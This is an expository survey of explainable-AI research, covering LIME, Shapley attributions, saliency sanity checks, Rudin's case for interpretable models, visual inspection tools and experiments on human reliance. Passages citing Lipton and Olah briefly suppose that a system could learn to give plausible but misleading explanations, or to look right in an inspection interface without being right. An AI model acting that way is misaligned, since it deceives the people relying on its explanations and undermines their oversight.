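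The researchers examined one classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism, and correctly labelled 94 per cent of the messages held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. On websites about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57 per cent.

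In a test of faithfulness, LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of the features used by simple models that relied on at most ten for any prediction. Nobody can run this check on a deep network, because there is no list of the right features to compare with. In another test, 27 graduate students were shown a "wolf" classifier that really detected snow. Ten trusted it before they saw LIME's explanations, and three did afterwards.

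LIME can explain a prediction only in terms of the parts of the input it switches on and off. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that if a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", no selection of image patches will show that the sepia tone is the reason. And if the model is far from linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

### Sharing out the output

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all produce the same kind of explanation, called feature attribution, which consists of a starting value plus one number for each feature. They proposed choosing these numbers with the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

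Other researchers had already applied Shapley values to models. Lundberg and Lee proved that, for explanations of this form, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. Local accuracy means the starting value and the attributions add up to the model's output. Missingness means an absent feature gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its attribution does not fall.

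The attribution of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where F is the set of all features, the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in the group. The second bracket is the change in output when i joins the group. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. So the Shapley value is a feature's average effect over all the orders in which one could add the features.

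Suppose a model's output is 0.2 with neither of two features, 0.5 with only A, 0.3 with only B and 0.8 with both. There are two possible orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B, then A | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A gets 0.4 and B gets 0.2, and together they account for the whole change of 0.6 from 0.2 to 0.8.

Removing A would lower the output by 0.5, from 0.8 to 0.3, but a user could easily take its attribution of 0.4 to be the size of that drop. The two features together raise the output by more than the sum of their separate effects, and the averaging hides this. A different model, with outputs of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 in the same four cases, has no such interaction but gets the same attributions.

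The user also cannot tell from the numbers whether the model is right to rely on A. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. This pattern was real in the data, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A correct attribution would show asthma lowering the predicted risk, but only someone who knew about the treatment would see that using the model to decide who needs care could kill people.

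LIME can give different numbers for the two-feature model. Suppose it gives the original input a weight of 1, the copies with one feature missing a weight of 1/2, and the copy with both missing a weight of 1/4. The best-fitting linear model then gives A about 0.43 and B about 0.23. If σ is so small that more distant copies hardly count, A gets 0.5 and B gets 0.3, which are the drops from removing each feature alone. Lundberg and Lee objected that LIME's weights were chosen by rule of thumb, and derived weights that make its regression return Shapley values. Their version, Kernel SHAP, requires the linear model to match the original model's output exactly when all features are present and when none are.

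Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation, since 20 features already form more than a million groups, so programs usually estimate them from a sample. Most models also cannot run with a gap in the input, so the method has to define what leaving a feature out means. Lundberg and Lee defined f(S) as the average output given the known features, and their practical methods often simplify this by treating features as independent. For a loan model, that could mean combining one applicant's age of 20 with another's 30 years of employment, in which case the attributions would partly reflect the model's output for impossible applicants.

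### Maps that ignore the model

For image classifiers, researchers often used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter to the output. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the score for a class would change if a pixel changed slightly. Many people judged these maps by whether they picked out the object in the picture. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this test could be misleading, because some maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which uses no learned model.

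Their main test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output down. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on the model should change. Maps from plain gradients did change, as did those from Grad-CAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer. But maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. So did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM.

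Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the real one. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible, but whether a pixel counted for or against the class no longer bore any relation to the original map. Someone looking at the picture could easily have missed the difference.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible-looking parts of handwritten digits, even though the network had learned nothing about what makes a digit a 0. The researchers gave the example of a model trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a method produces the same map for this model as for one trained on the real diagnoses, it cannot have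 explained how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

The verdict on particular methods is less certain than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network, so it passed. It may have failed before partly because the pictures contained little else to highlight. Passing shows only that a map depends on the model, not that the map is right. Researchers still use the test as a minimum check, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

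### Methods that disagree

Practitioners often run several explanation methods on the same prediction and compare the results, because they have no correct explanation to check against. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two of them almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

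Hardly any of them cared whether the numbers matched, since 24 said values from different methods are not comparable. They worried when methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards the denial of a loan in one explanation and against it in another. Krishna and colleagues defined measures of these disagreements. The simplest, feature agreement, is the fraction of the top k features that two explanations share. If two methods' top five lists have three features in common, their feature agreement is 0.6.

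Researchers compared six explanation methods on four datasets and confirmed that popular methods often disagree. They then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Two methods can disagree and both be correct, because they may measure different things. For the two-feature model, 0.4 is the correct average effect of A, and 0.5 is the correct effect of removing A from the full input. But a data scientist who sees only two bar charts cannot easily tell whether the methods measure different things or one of them is wrong.

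The problem persists with newer models. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) compared six attribution methods on language classifiers and looked for biases that come from the method, such as favouring particular words or positions in the text.

Models that generate text add further difficulties. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several. One is deciding what counts as the output, which could be the score of the next token (a word or part of one), the probability of the whole answer, or whether the answer is correct. It is also unclear what to use as features, because single words are often too small to carry the meaning. *CafGa* (2025) presents a tool that lets users group words into the units they want scored. Shapley's guarantees also assume that a model always gives the same output for the same input, but language models often don't. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025)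 showed in *llmSHAP* that whether the guarantees hold depends on how one implements the calculation.

A language model generates each word based on its own earlier words as well as the user's prompt, so an attribution may assign most of the credit for a word to the words the model produced just before it. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) warns against reading such a result as showing which part of the prompt mattered, and proposes that every attribution come with an exact statement of what is being attributed to what.

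### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018) went further, arguing in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that always matched the model would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong the other 10 per cent, and users cannot tell when.

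Even an explanation that predicts every output correctly may give the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replied that the linear model could not show what COMPAS computed, because COMPAS might use only factors like age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data.

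She wanted people to use models they could understand by design. An algorithm called CORELS had learned one from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, and it fits in a sentence: predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors; otherwise predict no arrest. CORELS finds the list of rules that minimises

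share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, for example, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. The three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors. If clerks mistyped 1 per cent of those entries at random, about 73 per cent of forms would contain at least one mistake.

Rudin also rejected the widespread belief that interpretable models are less accurate. A chart in DARPA's XAI announcement had illustrated this belief without any data. In her own work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent. Being able to read the models helped more, because the team could find and correct errors in the data. She proposed a rule that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model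 performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates this rule and places the burden of proof on whoever deploys the black box.

The argument is strong for tabular data with meaningful features, such as age and prior arrests. The COMPAS example supports it less than it seems to. Rudin noted that COMPAS is probably simple enough to understand and is a black box only because its owner keeps it secret, which is a reason to publish the formula but has little bearing on neural networks.

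The main reply is that many modern models have no known alternative designed to be understandable. Ribeiro and colleagues had made LIME work with any model partly because many of the best classifiers were not interpretable. Nobody has a readable list of rules that can translate a document or write a program as well as a large language model. Rudin conceded that interpretability is much harder to define for images and that building interpretable models takes more effort and expertise, but thought that designers could still make image models partly interpretable without losing accuracy. Lipton had already worried that some arguments against black boxes would rule out any model able to match people at complex tasks. Where no interpretable equivalent exists, the choice is between an imperfect explanation, no explanation and not using the model.

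### What "interpretable" means, and how to test it

Applying Rudin's rule also requires a way to tell which models are interpretable. Lipton argued that researchers used "interpretable" to mean several things without defining any of them. Some meant transparency, which he divided into three forms. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step makes sense by itself. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training process, for example whether there is a proof that training will always reach the same solution. Other researchers meant post-hoc explanations, which may be useful without revealing how the model works.

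These properties can conflict. Nobody can simulate a linear model with thousands of features, even though people often call linear models interpretable and neural networks not. To match a neural network's accuracy, a linear model may also need inputs so heavily processed that they no longer mean much. Even a simple weight can be misleading. For example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity.

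Lipton thought people ask for interpretability when a model's training objective leaves out something they care about. A hiring model might predict productivity well and still break the law. He therefore asked researchers to state which kind of interpretability they were claiming and to show that their method achieved it. He also warned that an algorithm designed to satisfy people could learn to produce plausible but misleading explanations, much as admissions officers have cited "leadership" to disguise discrimination.

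Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human", so it depends partly on people. They complained that researchers' evidence for it was mostly that they knew it when they saw it. They also argued that not every system needs it, since people trust software that sorts letters by postcode because it is well tested and its mistakes do little harm. Explanation is useful when nobody can fully write down the goal, for example because fairness is too abstract or the list of possible failures is too long.

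Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation. In an application-grounded evaluation, the real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and researchers measure whether the explanations help them do it better. This is the most convincing and most expensive level, and Doshi-Velez and Kim credited the HCI community with the approach. They also suggested comparing a system's explanations with ones written by people.

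Human-grounded evaluation uses ordinary people and a simpler task. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation, or say what would have to change to produce a different output. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and measures a stand-in, such as the number of rules in a model. It makes sense only if earlier experiments have shown that the stand-in matters to people.

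By this standard, there was little evidence for the new algorithms. Local accuracy and consistency are mathematical properties, and proving them does not show that anyone understands Shapley values. LIME's wolf experiment, which used students and a deliberately bad classifier, was at the middle of the three levels. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (2018) adopted the same levels and noted that few studies had involved people.

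### How people explain things to each other

Tim Miller, an AI researcher at the University of Melbourne, thought his colleagues had overlooked a large body of knowledge about explanation. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science.

Miller argued that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else they had expected. In his example, a program labels a picture as a spider and a user asks why it is not a beetle. A good answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. Mentioning that it has no stinger would not help, because beetles have none either. Shapley values compare a prediction with the model's average output, which may not be the alternative the user has in mind. HCI researchers had reached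 the idea of contrastive explanation earlier, with Lim and Dey's work on "why not" explanations in 2009.

Explanations are also selective. An event can have many causes, but people give one or two, favouring those that are unusual or that someone could have controlled. Explanations are social too. Whether an explanation is good depends on what the listener already knows, as MYCIN's developers had found, and the listener can ask follow-up questions. Miller added that people find causes more satisfying than probabilities, even when the probabilities are correct.

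To see how much of this had reached AI, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, reviewed the 23 papers on the "related work" reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. Researchers in the field had contributed to the list, which was posted on the workshop's website. Miller and colleagues excluded a survey of the psychology of explanation and judged five of the other 22 papers to be off topic. Of the remaining 17, four cited relevant social science and one more built on it. Three were reviews or position papers with nothing to test, and only four of the other 14 had tested their explanations on people. Two of those four were LIME, which the list cites as a paper from the 2016 CHI workshop on human-centred machine learning, and Kulesza and colleagues' work on explanatory debugging.

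Miller and colleagues called the count a light survey, and 17 papers are too few to represent a whole field. They did not think every paper needed an experiment with people. They worried that AI researchers were building explanations for themselves, a concern Miller repeated in an invited talk recorded in *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018).

One study in Miller's survey found that people prefer simple explanations even when a more complicated one is more likely to be true. A system that imitates human explanation by following this preference could become more convincing but less faithful, as Lipton had warned. Kulesza and colleagues had found in 2013 that people formed the best mental models from the most complete explanations, so giving users only the one or two causes they would pick may not serve them best. Researchers still use Miller's account, for example in *On the Explainability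 of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), which studies how explanation methods work for art historians.

### A map of separate literatures

Abdul and colleagues, writing for CHI, studied the divide on a much larger scale. They started with 104 papers they knew to be important and 261 from a keyword search, then removed the irrelevant ones to get a core of 289. They collected 12,412 papers that cited the core and drew the whole set as a network, in which two core papers were close together if many later papers cited both. The network had 28 main clusters, which they grouped into nine communities.

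The densest part of the map was work on intelligent agents, recommender systems and context-aware systems, in the tradition of Bellotti and Edwards. Recent research on algorithmic fairness and interpretable machine learning was developing mostly on its own, with few links to HCI work on explanation or to the older literature on expert systems. Work on rule extraction, the attempt to turn a neural network into readable rules, was still active but also isolated. HCI researchers emphasised testing with real users, while fairness and interpretability researchers mostly used standard datasets. Within HCI, research on interaction design was far from the psychology of explanation.

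The authors chose part of the map's core by hand, and they acknowledged that this could have biased the result and that they had not covered philosophy and the social sciences. New papers have also had little time to be cited alongside older ones, so a young field will look more isolated than it is. But the map is consistent with Miller's small count and is based on far more evidence.

Abdul and colleagues wanted HCI researchers to take the lead in making the new systems understandable. HCI studies had shown that explanations could help people, but mainly with simple models such as naive Bayes, so Abdul and colleagues called for experiments with complex models and realistic data. They suggested returning to older techniques such as rule extraction, and drawing on psychology and research into how people learn software. They also noted a shift from helping individual users trust a system to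 holding institutions accountable for their algorithms, which would require knowledge of social settings as well as usability.

Abdul and colleagues' most concrete proposal was to let users explore a model's behaviour interactively, as visualisation researchers had long let people explore large datasets by filtering them and zooming in. Most explanations from AI research, including LIME's, were static and designed as if there were a single message to convey.

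## Visual tools for inspecting models, from 2015

Methods such as LIME explain one prediction at a time. If a model mislabels 300 test cases, its developer also needs to know what those cases have in common and whether a new version of the model would do better on them. An accuracy figure doesn't help much with either. Visualisation researchers had dealt with similar problems with other data by plotting thousands of items at once and letting people pick a few to examine, as Shneiderman's group did with films. From about 2015, they built tools that did the same for learned models.

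### Which cases fail, and what would change them

In *ModelTracker* (2015), Amershi, Chickering and colleagues argued that having to interrupt work on a model to analyse its errors discouraged developers from doing so. Their tool arranged every example by the score the model gave it, replacing several summary statistics and charts with one display from which developers could open any example. The scores help developers interpret errors, since a wrong answer with a score near 0.5 may just be a borderline case, while a confident wrong answer is more likely to come from a bad label or a missing feature.

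Google's What-If Tool added a way to ask hypothetical questions about a model. Like LIME, it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. In *The What-If Tool* (2019), Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues demonstrated it on 500 census records and two models that predicted whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. The tool plotted each person by the two models' scores, so people on whom the models disagreed appeared far from the diagonal. For one of these people, who had capital gains of $3,411, the linear model predicted a high income, but the neural network gave a score of only 0.336. When the user changed the capital gains to $20,000 and reran the network, the score rose to 0.991.

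The tool can also find the most similar person who got the opposite prediction, known as a counterfactual example. It adds up the differences between two people, feature by feature:

- For a number, the difference is the gap between the two values divided by the feature's standard deviation. If ages have a standard deviation of 13 years, two people 26 years apart differ by 2.
- For a category, the difference is 0 if the values match. Otherwise it is the probability that two random people in the data share a value, which is 0.5 for a feature that splits the data in half.

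For the person above, the nearest predicted high earner was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had no capital gains. This seems to contradict the first experiment, in which more capital gains raised the score. A third view explained the difference by plotting how the score changed when only that person's capital gains varied. The network had learned that small gains indicate a lower income and large gains a higher one, but it did not treat zero, the value for 90 per cent of people, like a small gain. The linear model could not learn this pattern, because its score can only rise or only fall as a feature grows. The counterfactual example alone would not have revealed it, since the two people differed in several ways.

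Users can also change the threshold score at which a model's answer becomes a yes, separately for each group. The tool raised the threshold for men and lowered it for women so that the census models would predict high incomes for similar shares of both groups. This gives users some control over decisions without retraining the model.

Wexler and colleagues reported two bugs that the tool exposed. A researcher noticed that one feature's plot was flat for every case, although the feature should have mattered a lot. A programming error had kept the feature from reaching the model in production. An engineer comparing two versions of a medical model saw that the older one nearly always predicted higher values. The older version's code had swapped patients' first and last measurements.

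### Which units respond to which inputs

Neither bug required looking inside a model, but for other errors, developers wanted to know what the network's units, or neurons, were doing. Each neuron produces a number, called its activation, for each input. ActiVis, which Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) built at Facebook, displayed activations as a grid with a row for each input and a column for each neuron in a layer, using darker grey for stronger activation. A row could also show the average for a group of inputs, such as all questions that begin with "What is".

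Kahng and colleagues illustrated this with a classifier that sorted questions by the kind of answer they called for. It misclassified "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" as asking for a description rather than a number. Correctly and incorrectly classified questions activated the neurons very differently, and the "What is" group showed no clear pattern. This suggested that the model had not learned to distinguish between kinds of "What is" question, and that the developer should try training it on longer sequences of words.

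An average can hide differences within a group. A neuron that is fully active for half of the cases and inactive for the other half has the same average activation as one that is half active for every case. Facebook researchers warned that more summary statistics could also mislead, so the designers added a scatterplot with a dot for each case.

LSTMVis, from Harvard, was for recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and update a list of numbers, called hidden states, after each word. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, let users test a guess about these numbers in three steps:

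1. The user selects a phrase and a threshold, and the tool finds the hidden states that stay above the threshold throughout the phrase.
2. The user can narrow the selection to states that are below the threshold just before or after the phrase.
3. The tool searches the data for other phrases that switch on as many of the same states as possible, and lists the 50 best matches.

Strobelt and colleagues first tried this on an artificial language of nested brackets, and found several states that were active only at the fourth level of nesting. They then trained a network to predict the next word in ordinary English. When they selected the noun phrase "a very marked improvement", all the matches were also noun phrases, though nobody had taught the network grammar. They treated this only as a clue and checked it outside the tool on a much larger set of phrases, where the patterns of active states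 separated noun phrases from verb phrases. Single states rarely had a clear meaning in text, apart from a few that tracked features such as quotation marks and brackets.

### A network small enough to see whole

TensorFlow Playground, also from Google, was made for people learning how neural networks work. It runs in a web browser and trains a small network to separate orange and blue dots on a square. Because the network's only basic inputs are a dot's two coordinates, the Playground can show a unit's response to every possible input as a small heat map. It draws this map inside each unit, so learners can watch the network combine straight boundaries into curved ones (Smilkov, Carter and colleagues, 2017, *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks*).

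Learners can change the number of layers and units, the learning rate, the noise in the data and several other settings, and immediately see the effect. They can also add inputs, which helps when, for example, the blue dots form a disc surrounded by orange ones. A linear classifier that uses only the coordinates x₁ and x₂ fails here because no straight line separates the two colours. With x₁² and x₂² added, the same classifier can separate them with a circle, because x₁² + x₂² is the squared distance from the centre.

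Smilkov and colleagues based the Playground's design on Shneiderman's idea of direct manipulation. Google used the tool in its internal machine learning course and later opened the course to the public, according to *GAN Lab* (2018). The evidence that it helps people learn is informal. Its designers saw onlookers laugh and gasp as a network failed to separate two spirals, and people on Reddit competed to solve the problem, but the designers did not report testing what learners understood afterwards. Other teachers have adopted the format, and *Quantum Machine Learning Playground* (2025) applies it to models for quantum computers.

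### The image that most excites a unit

A photograph has far more than two numbers, so nobody can draw a unit's response to every possible photograph. Feature visualisation instead searches for an image that activates the unit strongly. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, compare it to a method in neuroscience, in which researchers look for the stimuli that make a brain cell fire. The search tries to find

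the image x that maximises a(x) − λ × R(x)

Here a(x) is the unit's activation and R(x) is the regulariser, a penalty for images that look unnatural. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts. One common penalty adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. The search then works as follows:

1. Start with random noise.
2. Shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random.
3. Run the network and calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the objective.
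4. Change every pixel a little in the direction that raises it, and repeat from step 2.

Without such constraints, the result is mostly noise, because fine patterns that never occur in photographs can activate a unit strongly. Suppose a noisy image has an activation of 10 and a penalty of 8, while a smoother image has an activation of 8 and a penalty of 2. The noisy image scores higher when λ = 0, but the smoother one scores higher when λ = 0.5, by 7 to 6.

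Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert explained in *Feature Visualization* (2017) that the choice of constraint affects what people see. Penalising sharp changes removes noise but also discourages real edges. The random shifts in step 2 favour patterns that still activate the unit when moved slightly. A third option is to train another model on real photographs and search only among images it can generate. These images look the most realistic, but it may be unclear which parts come from the unit and which from the other model.

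A single image can also give the wrong impression. One unit's image showed eyes and the top of a dog's head. When Olah and his co-authors searched for several images at once and favoured images that differed from one another, some had no eyes, and the unit seemed to respond mainly to fur. Photographs from the dataset, including one of a spoon with a fur-like texture, largely confirmed this. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, so no single label would have described it.

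### Flattening hundreds of dimensions

Another way to study a large network is to record its activations for many real inputs and draw each set as a dot. If a layer has 512 units, its response is a list of 512 numbers, or a point in 512 dimensions, which a projection has to reduce to two. The simplest common method, principal component analysis, keeps the directions in which the points vary most. Another, t-SNE, tries to keep neighbours together:

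1. It turns the distances between the original points into probabilities p, which are high for close neighbours and almost zero for distant pairs.
2. It scatters the points on a plane and calculates similar probabilities q from their distances there.
3. It moves the points little by little to reduce the mismatch, which is the sum of p × log(p / q) over all pairs.

No method can preserve every distance on a flat map. In a plane, at most three points can all be equally far from one another. In three dimensions four can, like the corners of a tetrahedron, and in 512 dimensions 513 can, so a flat map of those 513 points has to misrepresent most of the distances between them. With t-SNE, p is large only for neighbours, so separating two neighbours raises the mismatch a lot, while putting two distant points at the wrong distance barely changes it. A tight group on the map therefore usually reflects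 real similarity, but the gap between two groups is a poor measure of how different they are.

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, also warned that a map can change with the settings and with the choice between t-SNE and UMAP, a newer method. They noted that maps of two layers do not line up, and that maps of two slightly different models are hard to compare, which makes the maps less useful to developers who want to know what a change to a model did.

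Projections may also be a poor place to start. Strobelt and colleagues tried applying Shneiderman's well-known advice, to give people an overview first and let them zoom in and filter later, to hidden states. On large datasets the overviews revealed few patterns that made sense, so LSTMVis starts with a phrase the user has chosen and searches for similar ones.

### Distill

*Feature Visualization* and the activation atlases appeared in Distill, an online journal whose articles contained interactive diagrams. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, also published in Distill, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) argued that machine learning researchers had invented ways to analyse networks but neglected the interfaces, and that HCI researchers had made little use of these methods in the interfaces they designed.

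Their article combined the methods into interfaces. A list of the units active for a photograph of a Labrador means nothing to a reader, so the authors put each unit's feature visualisation beside its activation, which shows the reader pictures that resemble floppy ears, snouts and fur. The authors also estimated each unit's contribution to the answer, called its attribution, by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the output changes with it. The layers still had tens of thousands of activations for one photograph, so the authors used an algorithm to combine those that tended to occur together into a few groups. This makes the display readable but loses detail.

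They admitted that these interfaces could mislead, because some units have several meanings and attribution methods may be unreliable. They also warned that a model trained with feedback from such an interface might learn to look right in the interface without being right.

Carter and colleagues combined feature visualisation with projection. They ran a million photographs through an image classifier, recorded the activations at one random position in each, and used UMAP to place these activations on a plane. They then divided the plane into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell and drew an image for each average. The result looked like a map, with regions for animal heads, fur, plants and water.

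When they compared the parts of the map that supported "grey whale" and "great white shark", one image on the shark side looked like both a shark's mouth and the red stitching on a baseball. So they pasted a small baseball into a picture of a grey whale, and the classifier's answer changed to great white shark. They tested ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs, and the classifier's answer changed to the predicted class about two times in five. This test is better evidence than a plausible picture, because the map led to a prediction that could have failed. But they chose the patches by hand and tested only one model.

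The journal Distill paused publication in July 2021 (Distill, 2021). Its volunteer editors had spent more than 50 hours on some early articles, helping with diagrams and writing as well as reviewing, and several had burned out. They were also mentoring authors whose work they might have to reject, and critics objected that editors published their own articles in the journal. The founders had hoped a journal would earn interactive work more academic credit. The editors no longer believed this, since open-minded institutions valued good articles wherever they appeared and conservative ones had not changed. They thought the main obstacle was the effort and the rare mix of scientific and design skills these articles required. They advised authors to publish on their own websites or at venues like the VISxAI workshop.

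### Who used the tools, and what studies found

Most users of these tools were professionals. Wexler and colleagues hoped the What-If Tool would reach journalists, activists and civil society groups, but it required a trained model and a dataset, so in practice its users already had some experience with machine learning. Strobelt and colleagues considered people who apply ready-made networks to be the largest group of users, but designed LSTMVis for those who build or train them. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (2018) found that tools for non-experts were mostly educational.

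| Tool | Who took part | How | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelTracker | Practitioners building real models, and participants in an experiment | Six months of usage data, and a controlled comparison with traditional tools | Frequent use; people preferred it, and their models were no worse |
| LSTMVis | Visitors to its website | 300 days of web statistics | About 19,500 page views, but only about 10 per cent of users tried the demo |
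| ActiVis | Three Facebook staff | One hour each, on their own models | Found unused neurons and words that strongly activated the network |
| What-If Tool (early version) | Four teams and eight individuals at Google | Two to three weeks in their daily work, then interviews | Feedback for the redesign |

Only the ModelTracker study had a comparison group, and people liked the tool more but did not build better models with it. The case studies show that experts can find real problems using these tools, but not how often, or whether they would have found the same problems without them. One of the Facebook staff decided to change her model's training after seeing the unused neurons, but Kahng and colleagues did not report whether the change helped, and left the tool's effect on training to a longer study.

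Designers also knew little about how people read these displays. Hohman, Head and colleagues built *Gamut*, a visual tool, partly to study how data scientists understand models. In later experiments, data scientists often misread explanation plots.

### Tools for language models

Large language models make the problem of scale worse. Strobelt and colleagues found it hard to analyse more than 500 hidden states together, and a modern language model has thousands in every layer. Since about 2019, developers have built interactive tools for inspecting language models, such as BertViz and the Language Interpretability Tool, but these are mainly for experts.

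*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application from Berlin for people without that expertise. ELIA combines three views of a language model with seven billion parameters. A heat map shows how much each word of the prompt affected the answer. A three-dimensional projection places the prompt among known types of task, such as summarising or naming capital cities. A graph traces how information passes through the model's layers. A second AI model describes each display in words. Other interfaces, from 2023 on, let users change a model's internal state directly.

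ELIA also splits each description into separate claims and checks them. It compares claims about numbers with the data, and uses the model that wrote the description to check vaguer ones. For one kind of heat map, 59 of 68 claims passed. For the other displays, the pass rate ranged from 88 to 100 per cent. A claim that passes matches the analysis, but the analysis may still misrepresent the language model. To test the graphs, Eidt and Feldhus disabled the parts that the graphs marked as important, which changed the model's output much more than disabling random parts.

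Eighteen computer science students tried ELIA and answered three multiple-choice questions about each view. Novices got 95 per cent right, intermediate users 98 per cent and experts 100 per cent, and the link between experience and score was not statistically significant. Eidt and Feldhus concluded that the system had helped novices catch up, but the high scores could also mean that the questions were too easy to reveal a difference. No group used the displays without the written descriptions for comparison. The students found the heat map the hardest to use. They rated the projection's clarity at a median of 5 out of 5, although a projection that looks clear can still misplace most of its points.

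## Experiments on whether explanations help people decide, from 2018

A common argument for explanations is that they help people decide when to follow a model. A doctor who sees the reasons for a prediction should be able to accept it when the reasons make sense and overrule it when they don't. Few researchers had tested this by 2018. In the experiments that followed, researchers typically showed all participants the same predictions but only some of them explanations, then compared their decisions.

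### What the experiments measure

An explanation can improve one outcome and leave another unchanged or worse. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 user studies and sorted their measures into trust, understanding, usability and the joint performance of person and model. Four narrower measures matter most for decisions:

- **Predicting the model:** how closely a person can guess the model's output for a new case.
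- **Catching errors:** how often the person notices that an output is wrong.
- **Appropriate reliance:** accepting the model's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance.
- **Complementary performance:** a result in which person and model together do better than either alone.

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and a person accepts or rejects each answer. With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one gives the right one, and the reverse, so:

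joint score = model's right answers − right answers rejected + wrong answers rejected

A person who rejects 10 of the 20 wrong answers and 6 of the 80 right ones scores 80 − 6 + 10 = 84. The model alone scores 80, so if the person would score 82 alone, this is complementary performance. Suppose an explanation makes the person more willing to accept every answer, so they reject only 3 of the wrong ones and 2 of the right ones. Their score falls to 81, lower than they would get alone.

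| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 10 | 17 |
| Right answers rejected, out of 80 | 6 | 2 |
| Answers accepted, out of 100 | 84 | 95 |
| Joint score | 84 | 81 |

A study that measured only agreement with the model would count this explanation as a success.

Joint accuracy can also mislead when the model is much better than the person. Suppose the model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the person rejects 5 of the 10 wrong answers and 20 of the 90 right ones, for a score of 75. If an explanation leads the person to reject only 2 wrong answers and 8 right ones, the score rises to 84. But the person now catches fewer of the model's errors, and would have scored 90 by accepting every answer.

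Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that much of the evidence in favour of explanations came from situations where the model would have done better alone. In the recent studies they reviewed, explanations had improved people's accuracy, but not to the model's level. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51 per cent, the model alone 87 per cent and the two together 75 per cent.

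### A readable model and an overpriced flat

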